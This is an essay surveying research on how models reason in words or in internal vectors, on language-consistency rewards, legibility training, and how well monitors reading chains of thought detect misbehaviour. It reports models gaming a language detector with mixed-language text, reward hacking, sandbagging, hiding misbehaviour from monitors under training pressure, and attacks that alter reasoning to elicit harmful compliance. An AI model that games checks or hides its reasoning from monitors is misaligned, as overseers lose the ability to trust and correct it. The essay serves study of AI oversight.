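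These results also show that an instruction is a weak constraint. The model followed it on easy problems but ignored it on harder ones, where a reader would most need to check the working.

Reinforcement learning can enforce the rule more reliably. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared several ways of enforcing it in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026). They trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters on mathematics in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The simplest constraint adds 0.1 to the reward when a language detector identifies the whole response as being in the question's language.

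Their own method gradually raises the share of reasoning steps that the model is rewarded for writing in the new language. It starts from a model that has learned to write some steps in that language and the rest in English. A correct response receives a reward of 1, plus a bonus of 0.1 if the share of steps in the new language reaches a threshold. The threshold starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points whenever 90% of correct responses reach it, up to a maximum of 95%.

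The third method in their comparison, M-Thinker, comes from *Think Natively* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025). A response in the wrong language, or in more than one, earns −1. Any other response earns

accuracy × (1 + alignment),

where accuracy is 1 or 0. Alignment, a number from 0 to 1, measures how far the intermediate results agree with those in the model's own correct English solution to the same problem. Another language model judges this. A right answer can therefore earn up to twice as much if the model reasons as it would have done in English. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters this way. They report nearly 100% language consistency together with much better accuracy, so that the usual trade-off between the two almost disappears.

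Wang and colleagues ran M-Thinker again under their own conditions. On a set of competition problems, the models with eight billion parameters scored as follows, averaged over the five languages:

| Training | Accuracy | Steps in the language of the question | Accuracy on English questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 40.0% | 7.3% | 46.1% |
| Bonus for the language of the whole response | 31.8% | 98.2% | 39.8% |
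| M-Thinker | 38.8% | 93.6% | 45.4% |
| Gradually rising threshold | 38.3% | 97.6% | 45.0% |

The simple bonus lowered accuracy by 8.2 points and the gradual method by 1.8. With the smaller models, the gradual method didn't lower accuracy, which was 33.0% compared with 32.9% for training on correct answers only, while the simple bonus lowered it by 6.1 points. The models didn't all start from the same examples, so the choice of reward doesn't explain every difference. But when the researchers removed only the rising threshold from their method, so that every increase in the new language was rewarded immediately, accuracy was lower throughout training, so the pace of the change evidently matters.

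The last column suggests that some of the loss did not come from Thai or Korean being harder to reason in. The model trained with the simple bonus also lost 6.3 points on English questions, where it could use its strongest language, so the bonus seems to have made training less effective overall. The unconstrained model reasoned almost entirely in English, yet it scored about six points lower on questions in the other languages than on English ones. It may have had more trouble understanding those questions, which changing the reasoning language would not fix.

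Imposing a language on a finished model lowered accuracy far more than the gradual method did. On an easier test, Wang and colleagues started the standard Qwen3-8B's reasoning with the word "Okay" in the language of the question. The model then wrote about 96% of its steps in that language, but its average accuracy was 37.4%, compared with 65.4% when they only asked it to use the language and it mostly didn't. The gradual method lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points on the same test. This supports the suspicion that blocking English in QwQ overstated how much accuracy a model would lose if the constraint were present during training.

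A KL penalty kept the models close to their habit of reasoning in English and slowed their switch to the chosen language, so the researchers replaced the reference model whenever the divergence from it passed 0.2. Keeping a model close to a reference and making it reason in a chosen language are both forms of natural-language regularisation, but they can conflict.

### Passing the language check without following the rule

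M-Thinker had good accuracy in the reproduction, but the detector often classified its reasoning as Thai or another target language when it contained many Chinese and English words. Wang and colleagues think the model had learned to earn both rewards with this mixture. In their explanation, relying on the English and Chinese patterns in which it reasons best made its intermediate results match the English solution, and adding enough of the target language got the text past the detector.

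A response counted as successful only if its answer was right and a minimum share of its steps were in the target language. With the minimum at 80%, M-Thinker scored 38.2% and the gradual method 37.9%. At 95%, M-Thinker fell to 22.9% and the gradual method only to 34.3%.

This casts some doubt on the claim that M-Thinker nearly removes the trade-off. The test isn't decisive, because Wang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and used different base models from Zhang and colleagues. They saw little gaming with the simple bonus, which relied on the same kind of detector. The difference may be that the model could earn more of M-Thinker's alignment reward by thinking in English.

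A model that mixes Thai and English to satisfy a detector isn't hiding anything serious, but the pattern matters for more ambitious constraints because any automatic measure of readability will pass some unreadable text. If the model can get more reward by writing such text, training will tend to produce it.

A system can largely avoid the loss in capability from reasoning in a weaker language and still be auditable. It can reason in English about a question in Thai, for example, and a monitor can read the English. Thai users would need a translation, which could introduce errors. This puts them at a disadvantage, but it doesn't mean that human language itself limits what the system can do.

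### Solutions that a person can check

A solution can be in perfect English and still be too terse or disordered to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They used GPT-4-family models on grade-school mathematics, before reasoning models came into general use. Training a model only to get answers right made it more accurate, but its solutions looked very unlike human ones and became harder for people with limited time to check.

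Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier. The verifier scores each solution from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be correct. In its "helpful" role, the prover tries to convince the verifier with correct solutions, and in its "sneaky" role, with wrong ones. In each round, the researchers trained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, then trained the prover against the new verifier.

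In theory, the prover's reward must meet two conditions. Any solution that fits the prover's role must get a higher reward than any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, more convincing ones must get higher rewards. A reward of 1 + v for solutions that fit the role and 0 for those that don't meets both conditions, where v is the score for how convincing the solution is. A helpful prover would then get 1.9 for a correct solution with a score of 0.9, 1.3 for a correct one with a score of 0.3, and 0 for a wrong one, however convincing.

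Training with such a reward made the prover more accurate than at the start but less accurate than a model trained for correctness alone, though the gap narrowed in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax". It appeared even though the reward uses legibility only to choose between correct solutions, which in principle shouldn't reduce accuracy.

Although the verifier was a much smaller model, training the helpful prover to convince it also made that prover's solutions easier for people to check. Over the rounds, human judges with limited time got better at recognising these solutions as correct, but worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions as the flaws became more subtle. The same training can therefore also produce a model that is good at writing convincing mistakes, and someone has to make sure that only the helpful model is used.

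The game rewards solutions whose correctness a reader can judge, but Kirchner and colleagues state that this ignores how the prover arrived at them. Most other attempts to make text legible share this weakness. Such legibility is enough for an auditor worried about wrong answers, but not for one who wants to know whether the model was pursuing some other goal.

A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), splits the work between two models to avoid the loss. One model solves the problem and stays fixed during training. The other, the translator, learns to turn the finished solution into a form that a verifier can check. The system kept its accuracy while its solutions became more legible, though nobody has yet measured the improvement with human readers.

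The paper also suggests another cause of the original tax. In the 2024 game, the prover had to write its checkable solution without a chain of thought first. It had to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text, so making the explanation clearer could get in the way of solving the problem. If so, part of the tax came from an older way of using language models, and the tax would be smaller for a model that reasons before it answers.

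DeepSeek-AI made a similar division in R1. The model writes its reasoning and then a summary, and the reward for helpfulness applied only to the summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. Such arrangements keep accuracy high because they leave the original reasoning alone. But an auditor who reads only the translation or the summary depends on it to preserve whatever matters, including things the solver did for reasons unrelated to the answer. The original reasoning is still better evidence if someone can read it.

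Length is an obstacle too. The mathematics samples in R1's later training averaged about 6,100 tokens, or several thousand words per problem. As Xie and colleagues' model improved, its responses grew from about 500 tokens to about 2,000, but they found that longer responses weren't reliably better. Some of the extra text may therefore be unnecessary, though they didn't test how requiring shorter responses would affect accuracy.

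The losses in the following table are measured from different starting points, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. None of the studies tested a model rewarded for reasoning that is both faithful and easy to follow, which auditing would ideally require.

| Study | Constraint | Model and task | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Reward for the share of words in the target language | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, mathematics and coding | Little or none in mathematics, slight in coding |
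| Li and colleagues | No English words while a finished model answers in Chinese | QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH500 | 5.6 points, but a gain on Chinese entrance exam questions |
| Xie and colleagues | None imposed | Qwen2.5-7B, logic puzzles | Not measured, but responses with foreign words scored lower |
| Shafique and Marchisio | Instruction to reason in the language of the question | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, mathematics in eight languages | Not isolated, but probably large in Swahili |
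| Wang and colleagues | Bonus for the language of the whole response | Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics in five languages | 8.2 points |
| Wang and colleagues | Gradually rising share of steps in the language of the question | The same | 1.8 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, as reproduced by Wang and colleagues | Penalty for the wrong language, and a reward for matching the model's English reasoning | The same | 1.2 points, with some gaming of the language check |
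| Kirchner and colleagues | Solutions that a smaller model can check | GPT-4 family, grade-school mathematics | Some accuracy, shrinking in later rounds |
| *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* | A separate model makes the solution checkable | A fixed solver and a trained translator | None in accuracy, with the extra computation of a second model |

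## Experiments with reasoning carried in vectors instead of words

The models in those training experiments all wrote out their reasoning. Researchers have also built models that do part of their reasoning in vectors and write nothing until they have finished. Comparing these models with ones that write out their steps is a more direct way to measure how much capability a model loses by reasoning in words. The two main designs are Coconut and recurrent depth.

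### Counting layers in a four-layer model

Suppose a model has four layers. An ordinary forward pass runs all four and produces a vector, which the program uses to pick the next token. The following pass starts from the stored vector for that token.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut (from "chain of continuous thought"), a method that skips choosing a token and uses the model's final vector as the next input. One special marker switches the model into this mode and another switches it back to writing. A model with four layers that passes on three vectors before it writes goes through its layers four times, or 16 layers in a row, before it produces a readable token.

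A model with recurrent depth does its extra work inside a single forward pass. It might run layer 1 once, layers 2 and 3 four times, and layer 4 once:

| Design | Layers run before the next token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 4 |
| Coconut with three vectors | 4 × 4 = 16, then 4 for each later token |
| Recurrent depth, middle two layers run four times | 1 + 2 × 4 + 1 = 10, for every token |

An ordinary four-layer model that writes three words of reasoning before its answer also runs 16 layers, but a reader sees a word after every four layers. In a recurrent-depth model, the number of loops limits how much unread computation goes into each token.

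### Where vectors won and where words won

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on three sets of problems. GSM8k contains grade-school arithmetic word problems. ProntoQA and ProsQA contain logic puzzles about invented categories. A ProsQA puzzle might state that Alex is a grimpus and that every grimpus is a rorpus, along with facts that don't help solve it. The model has to find the chain of facts that connects Alex to the right category.

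The model first learned from solutions with every step written out. The researchers then replaced the first step with vectors, then the first two, and so on until only the answer was left in words. They used one vector per step for the logic puzzles and two for arithmetic. As controls, they trained other models on the same schedule but put a fixed "pause" marker where each vector would have been, or nothing at all. The percentages of correct answers were:

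| Training | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Written steps | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Same schedule, pause markers instead of vectors | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Same schedule, nothing instead of vectors | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Vectors from the start, no gradual schedule | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

On arithmetic, the model that wrote out its steps scored 8.8 points higher than Coconut. Coconut achieved two-thirds of the improvement that written steps brought, using six vectors instead of about 23 tokens. On ProsQA, Coconut scored almost 20 points higher. The model that wrote out its steps tended to commit to one path early, and when it reached a dead end, it sometimes made up a fact to continue.

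On ProsQA, a control model with pause markers instead of vectors scored 96.6%, so nearly all the gain came from gradually removing the written steps. The vectors made a clear difference only on arithmetic, where they beat the pause markers by ten points but did worse than written reasoning. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computing capacity may not have been what limited the models on the logic puzzles.

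On ProsQA, writing out steps was barely better than answering at once. The version of GPT-2 that wrote out its steps often failed to go back and try another path. Later reasoning models do this in words, so the comparison probably understates what written reasoning can achieve on such puzzles.

### Later tests on larger models

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so Coconut's scores are now mainly of historical interest. Other researchers have rebuilt the method on newer models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used Llama and Qwen models with one and four billion parameters, and *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used four models with seven or eight billion.

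Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models' answers depend on the vectors. They gave each model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and swapped the intermediate steps between questions. If a model relies on its steps, steps from another question should lower its accuracy. For Qwen 2.5 7B, swapping the written steps lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.3%, but swapping the vectors lowered it only from 71.3% to 69.9%. The other three models showed much the same pattern.

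In another test, Zhang and colleagues altered either the written steps or the vectors to try to make models comply with harmful requests. On Llama 3 8B, altering the written steps worked half the time and altering the vectors worked 5% of the time. On Qwen, the rates were about 12% and 10%. They conclude that the vectors are little more than placeholders and that the models get their answers by other means, including shortcuts in the test data. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) makes a related case that a chess model relies more on what is stored in its weights than on the vectors it passes on.

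This conclusion may be too strong for vector reasoning in general. The models had learned to use their vectors on ProntoQA's logic puzzles, and a question about history or law may not need intermediate steps. GSM8k's math problems do need them, and on those problems Hao and colleagues' vectors clearly did better than pause markers.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, provide a better comparison of capability by testing two successors to Coconut on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In CODI, a single model acts as both teacher and student. As teacher it writes out its steps, and as student it uses six vectors instead. Training pulls the student's internal state just before the answer towards the teacher's. SIM-CoT adds a small decoder that must reconstruct each written step from the matching vector.

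On GSM8k, the model that wrote out its steps got 61.9% right, SIM-CoT 56.1%, CODI 55.5% and a model that answered immediately 25.5%. SIM-CoT and CODI therefore achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement that came from written steps, but still scored about six points below the model that wrote them. On commonsense questions, the model that answered immediately did best, with 68.3%, followed by CODI with 66.4%, SIM-CoT with 64.4% and the model with written steps with 62.9%, so reasoning in any form seems to have lowered accuracy there.

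The written steps in this comparison were bare equations such as 3 × 400 = 1200. Ferreira and colleagues left out the surrounding prose because keeping it lowers performance on the task. So at this size, sentences seem to reduce accuracy somewhat, but a model can avoid that by writing equations, which people read easily.

The problems were also short, averaging about three steps. Six vectors are a reasonable substitute for three equations, but R1's mathematics samples averaged about 6,100 tokens. These studies don't test whether vectors could replace reasoning of that length.

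### Why vector reasoning is harder to train

When a language model learns from written text, every token is known in advance, so the computer can work on the predictions for all positions at once. Coconut loses this advantage because each vector is the output of the previous pass, so training with n vectors takes n + 1 sequential passes. If vectors replaced R1's written reasoning at the same rate as on Coconut's arithmetic problems, a typical sample would need about 1,600 vectors. Producing a written chain of thought also takes many passes, but once it exists, the model can train on all its tokens in parallel.

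No one has written out reasoning in vectors for a model to imitate, as people have done extensively in words. Hao and colleagues hoped a model might find good vectors by itself from questions and answers. But without the gradual schedule, their model scored 14.4% on GSM8k, slightly less than one trained to answer immediately. Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT all need written solutions during training, though the finished models no longer write them.

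*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes two other designs that borrow from words in different ways. In SoftCoT, a small assistant model produces vectors for each question, and a trained layer converts them into a form the main model can use. Soft Thinking feeds back a blend of the stored vectors for ordinary tokens. If the model gives "add" a probability of 60% and "subtract" 40%, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "add" plus 0.4 times the one for "subtract". An observer could record those weights and use them to partly translate the vector into words.

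Self-improving systems that reason in vectors would also be harder to train with reinforcement learning. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, can learn only if attempts at the same question differ, and a language model's attempts differ because it picks tokens partly at random. In its basic form, Coconut picks no tokens while it reasons in vectors, so repeated attempts at a question would contain identical vectors and could differ only in the text that followed. Developers would need to add randomness in some other way.

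Recurrent depth avoids several of these problems. The loops must run in order, but the model can still process all positions in a text in parallel, and it needs only ordinary text for training. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model called Huginn this way. It has eight layers and repeats the middle four. With 32 repetitions, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

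Huginn took three attempts to train. In the first, the model ended up producing the same internal vector for every token in a text. In the second, it learned to ignore the result of the previous repetition, so 32 repetitions were no better than one. The third worked because the researchers changed how the layers scale their outputs and used a much lower learning rate. To save memory, they sent the training signal back through only the last eight repetitions.

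A looped model can learn when to stop looping. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave their model, Ouro, a gate that estimates after each loop the probability that it should stop there. If the gate gives 10% after the first loop and 50% after the second, the total probability of having stopped by then is 10% + 90% × 50% = 55%. With a threshold of 50%, the model would then write its token. Training tends to push the gate towards always using every loop, because later loops get more of the training signal, improve faster and so get still more of it. The Ouro team countered this with a reward for spreading the probability over different stopping points.

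### Looped models at equal size and at equal computation

Repeating a layer adds computation but no parameters. A looped model can therefore look excellent compared with a model that has the same number of parameters, but poor compared with one that does the same amount of computation. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) describes rumours linking GPT-6 Astra to this design, which have made the choice of comparison more important.

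Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 800 billion tokens. Geiping and colleagues compared an early version, trained on 180 billion tokens, with a twin model that had the same amount of training but ran the middle layers only once. Huginn scored 10.2% on GSM8k and the twin scored 2.2%. Their scores were closer on SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, at 80.6% and 73.2%. But Huginn used more computation per token, because each token passed through 132 layers in Huginn and eight in the twin.

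Huginn took much more computation to train than its parameter count suggests. Geiping and colleagues put the amount close to that of an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. OLMo 2, an ordinary model with seven billion parameters trained on four trillion tokens, used about as much. This is a rough comparison that multiplies parameters by training tokens and counts Huginn as a 32-billion-parameter model. OLMo 2 scored 66.2% on GSM8k, and the finished Huginn scored 42.1%. OLMo 2's developers also selected their training data more carefully, so looping isn't the only possible reason for the difference.

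Huginn reached its 42.1% with worked examples in the prompt and while writing out its own working. A looped model can therefore keep a readable chain of thought while doing more computation for each word, whereas Coconut's vectors take the place of written steps.

Ouro was trained on far more data, 7.7 trillion tokens, and runs its whole stack of layers four times. Zhu and colleagues report that the versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most tests. But running 2.6 billion parameters four times takes roughly as much computation as running an ordinary model with 10.4 billion, so the design saves memory, which is valuable on a phone, but not computation. Mixture-of-Recursions is meant to reduce computation by choosing the number of loops for each token separately, so that easy tokens get fewer.

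Zhu and colleagues also found that looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, but the looped ones were much better at combining facts. This would explain why looped models do best on reasoning tests.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, ran the comparison at equal computation. In 116 training runs, every model passed each token through 20 layers. The ordinary models had 20 different layers. Those with four loops had eight, two at each end and four in the middle that ran four times. The researchers then estimated how large an ordinary model would do as well as each looped one:

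effective parameters = parameters used once + r^0.46 × parameters in the loop,

where r is the number of loops. Four loops multiply the value of the looped layers by about 1.9 but their computation by 4. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops therefore does about as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, and costs as much to train as one with a billion.

Looped models did worse at every budget in these runs, by 0.03 to 0.06 nats with two loops and by 0.09 to 0.12 with eight. A nat is a unit of prediction error, and a gap of 0.06 means giving the right token about 6% less probability on average. Schwethelm and colleagues note, though, that earlier comparisons at equal computation found looped models worse at predicting text and recalling facts but as good or better on reasoning tests. They also found that sending the training signal back through only the last few loops, as Huginn's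 developers did, makes each loop less useful.

Two later studies are more favourable to looping. In *Truncate or Not?* (2026), models with two fully trained loops came within 0.008 nats of ordinary models that used the same computation, despite having 27 to 32% fewer parameters. With 8% more computation, one of them did better than its ordinary counterpart.

*SMELT* (2026), from a team at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, studied mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, but uses only a few of them for any token, so developers can add parameters without adding much computation. In one case, the team ran the middle six of 12 layers twice, so each token passed through 18 layers. To bring the computation back down, they shortened the model's vectors from 1,280 numbers to 1,056. They then raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to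 288 to restore the parameter count. The memory needed to process a text stayed nearly unchanged.

With all three budgets matched, the looped models performed better at every size up to 54 billion parameters. They needed 6.8 to 18.0% less training computation to predict text equally well, and the benefit was largest on code. Two loops worked better than three or four because the team had to make the model narrower to fit more loops. This is consistent with *Parcae* (2026), which found that the benefit of adding loops to a finished model levels off. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each extra loop also makes users wait longer and, in standard implementations, uses more memory.

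The *SMELT* result means that a developer who refused to loop would need about 7 to 22% more training computation for an equally good model. That is a noticeable penalty, but it isn't the penalty for reasoning in words, because a looped model of this kind runs only one and a half times as many layers per token and would still have to write out any long chain of reasoning.

It is uncertain how the saving changes in much larger models. The SMELT team's estimates rise to about 20% or a little more at ten times the computation of their main comparison, with margins of error that run from almost zero to about 50%. They say that predicting the saving at budgets a thousand times larger than that would require training runs at that scale. None of these experiments used a frontier model, so they don't measure how much capability such a model loses by reasoning in words.

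### Reading what the vectors contain

Researchers can still observe some of a model's reasoning when it uses vectors instead of words. Hao and colleagues made their ProsQA model switch to words after either one or two vectors, and recorded the probability it gave each category it could name next. In one puzzle, Alex belonged to four categories. After one vector, the model gave the highest probability, 33%, to one of them, "lempus". After two, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which can be reached only through one of the other three. The model had evidently kept several paths open, as the superposition proof would suggest.

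Ferreira and colleagues tested whether such methods are good enough for monitoring. They first trained the Llama models further so that the models would often follow hints, which were sentences in which the user suggests an answer. They then gave the models questions with and without a hint, and every hint suggested the correct answer. They counted a model as relying on the hint if adding it changed the model's answer to the suggested one. The monitor saw only the run with the hint and had to tell whether the model had relied on the hint.

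Some monitors were language models trained to judge text. For CODI and SIM-CoT, the text could be the answer alone or a translation of the vectors. The translation came from either SIM-CoT's own decoder or the logit lens, which lists the tokens the model would give the highest probability if it turned a vector into a word. The researchers also trained probes on the model's internal activity as it wrote its answer.

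They scored monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a case of hint use than to a case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. The monitors' training used the same kind of problem as the "familiar" columns here, whose figures follow from the scores on new problems and the reported changes:

| What the monitor reads | Familiar maths | New maths | Familiar commonsense questions | New commonsense questions |
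|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Internal activity of the model that writes its steps | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI, answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI, logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI, internal activity | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT, logit lens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT, decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
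| SIM-CoT, internal activity | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On familiar maths, a monitor with the translated vectors did almost as well as one with the written steps. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that vector reasoning isn't necessarily harder to monitor, and that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than the form of the reasoning. On new problems the vector models did worse, and for SIM-CoT on commonsense questions even the probe performed close to chance.

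Written steps helped in maths because they often contained evidence of what the model had done. In one case its equations led to 80, but it gave the hinted answer, 60. When the model had relied on the hint, the last equation contradicted the answer 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. Contradictions were much rarer on commonsense questions, where it is easier to argue for any answer.

SIM-CoT's decoder translates the model's reasoning unevenly. One problem asked for the total saved on two tubs of ice cream and four packets of milk. The model correctly answered 6, and the decoder produced two of the steps needed to reach that answer: 2 × 2 = 4, then 4 × 0.5 = 2 five times. On a problem about newspaper deliveries, the model gave the hinted answer, 193, and the decoder's output included 1980 − 198 = 1710 and 216 ÷ 3 = 72. A reader can't tell from this output whether the model copied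 the hint or the decoder failed. On commonsense questions, the decoder produced the same uninformative phrase about "People" every time.

Ferreira and colleagues cite other work with similarly partial results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered some of the intermediate calculations in Coconut and CODI with a method based on the logit lens. Cywiński and colleagues copied internal activity from one run into another to show that CODI's vectors can store such calculations. Ramjee used probes to detect misaligned reasoning planted in a Coconut-style model whose answers looked harmless.

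The looped model Ouro can produce a prediction after every loop, so researchers can see what it would have written if it had stopped earlier. Zhu and colleagues report that these intermediate predictions agree with the final output better than written reasoning does, and interpret this as a sign of greater faithfulness. These next-token predictions show when the model settled on a word, but they reveal little about why it chose that word.

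Monitoring may also get harder when models have an incentive to hide what they are doing. Ferreira and colleagues' models had no incentive to hide their use of hints, and the researchers cite evidence that models can learn to evade both probes and monitors that read text. They leave open whether vectors would still reveal hint use after reinforcement learning.

In this experiment, written steps could also be monitored without labelled examples. An off-the-shelf language model that read them scored 0.88 on familiar maths when given only a description of what to look for, while every monitor for the vector models had to learn from labelled examples of hint use. Developers can prepare such examples only for behaviour they already suspect, but a person reading written steps might also notice behaviour that nobody had thought of.

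## Tests of how much written reasoning reveals

To test whether readable reasoning is enough for an audit, researchers set up tasks in which they already know what the model did. They give its written reasoning to a monitor, usually a second language model, and count how often the monitor is right. Ferreira and colleagues' experiment with hints was a small test of this kind. Larger ones look for misbehaviour that would worry an auditor, especially reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. For example, a coding model might write a program that passes the few tests it can see and fails the rest.

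*Monitorability Is Trainable* summarises two influential findings from Baker, Huizinga and colleagues' *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A monitor that reads the chain of thought can do substantially better than one that sees only the prompt or the output. But training a model against such a monitor can teach the model to keep misbehaving while showing less sign of it in its reasoning.

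### How to score a monitor

If a model cheats on 5 tasks out of 100, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time and completely useless. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which presents a large set of tests, therefore uses a score called g-mean²:

g-mean² = (share of bad cases flagged) × (share of good cases left alone).

One way to score a monitor is to multiply the share of cheating it flags by the share of honest work it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and wrongly flags 10% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. Flagging by coin toss scores 0.25, while a monitor that catches 20% of the cheating with no false alarms scores only 0.20. Most auditors would still prefer that monitor to the coin toss.

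Some tests need a correction because nobody can tell which individual answers a hint has influenced. Suppose a model gives a certain answer in 20% of runs without a hint and 60% with it. A third of the answers given with the hint would have come anyway, so the monitor only has to attribute the other two-thirds to the hint. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out the correction, which divides the share of answers the monitor flags by the share the hint caused and caps the result at 1. A monitor that flags half of these answers scores 0.5 ÷ ⅔ = 75%.

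This correction can go wrong when the hint has little real effect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it, then kept every problem where the hint seemed to have an effect. Many of those effects were due to chance. In one OpenAI training run, this made sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, appear harder to detect late in training. The researchers now use some of each problem's runs to decide whether it counts and the rest to score it. With that method, too few problems showed a real effect after about step 600 to support any conclusion.

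### What the tests found

OpenAI's collection has 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Intervention evaluations change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can identify why the behaviour changed. Process evaluations use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of certain theorems, and test whether the monitor can identify which way the model used. Outcome-property evaluations test whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the code cheats.

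In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and final answer. OpenAI describes most frontier reasoning models as fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Monitors also did better when given more time to reason, especially when they could read the chain of thought.

Monitors did very badly on Scruples, a test of whether a model changes its moral judgments to please the user. One plausible reason is that a model can agree with someone without working anything out, so the user's influence need not appear in its written reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues' monitors also did worse on commonsense questions than on mathematics.

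When a chain of thought reveals too little, an auditor can ask the model follow-up questions, such as whether it made meaningful use of a hint. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that such questions improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was short. Most of the benefit came from the chain of thought the model wrote while answering, which revealed more than the answer itself.

For a self-improving system, it is important to know how training for results affects monitorability. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two large reinforcement learning runs on frontier models and found that it rose in the first steps, then changed little. Two runs are not many, and OpenAI says that much longer training could still reduce monitorability.

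*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also found that RLVR can make models more monitorable, and linked this to narrower, more predictable patterns of reasoning. The gains could be smaller when models were allowed longer responses in training, even if they performed better. Harder tasks were consistently less monitorable. This seems to conflict with the theory that hard tasks force a model to write its reasoning down, but even if the steps have to appear in the text, a monitor can still struggle to follow them or to pick out the ones that matter.

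### The computing price of easier monitoring

A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. To measure this, OpenAI trained a family of models, varying the amount of computation used in initial training by a factor of about 100. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that were equally capable.

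A small model that reasoned for a long time could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But it used more computation, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Suppose the large model uses 10 units of computation per token and needs 1,000 tokens, while the small one uses 1 unit per token and needs 20,000. The small model then uses twice as much computation, and users probably wait longer.

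A developer could instead use the small model's extra computation to let the large model reason for longer. The large model would then perform slightly better than the small one, but it would be much harder to monitor.

This is a direct drawback of making a model easier to audit. It is separate from any drawback of reasoning in words, because both models do that. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well. The tests also resembled the tasks used in training, so the trade-off could be different on other tasks.

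### Constraints on language and constraints on content

Requiring a model to reason in English seems harmless compared with forbidding it to mention cheating. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, explain why. They divide the total reward into one part that depends only on the model's output and shapes what it computes, and another that depends only on the text of its reasoning and shapes what it writes.

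Suppose a coding task has faulty tests, so that cheating is the easiest way to earn a high output reward, and a monitor lowers the reward whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. If a model cheats, it can satisfy both the tests and the monitor only by leaving the cheating out of its written reasoning.

If the second reward is for writing in capital letters, it doesn't interfere with an honest account, because a model can write in capitals that it is going to cheat. Kaufmann and colleagues call such rewards orthogonal. DeepSeek-AI's language-consistency reward would normally be orthogonal too, since a model can write a plan to cheat in plain English. Rewards can also be aligned, as when a model gets more reward for sound steps that lead to correct answers.

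The researchers tested these predictions on two tasks: inserting a hidden flaw into code and keeping track of coin flips. Monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the other rewards. Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to learn, which may explain why some earlier experiments put pressure on the reasoning without apparent harm.

The distinction between language and content isn't exact. In the coin task, a length penalty led the model to use abbreviations that obscured what it was reasoning about, although the penalty did not mention content. A constraint is safe if an honest account of the model's reasoning can still satisfy it. By that standard, requiring a language in which the model reasons poorly is riskier than requiring the one it reasons in best.

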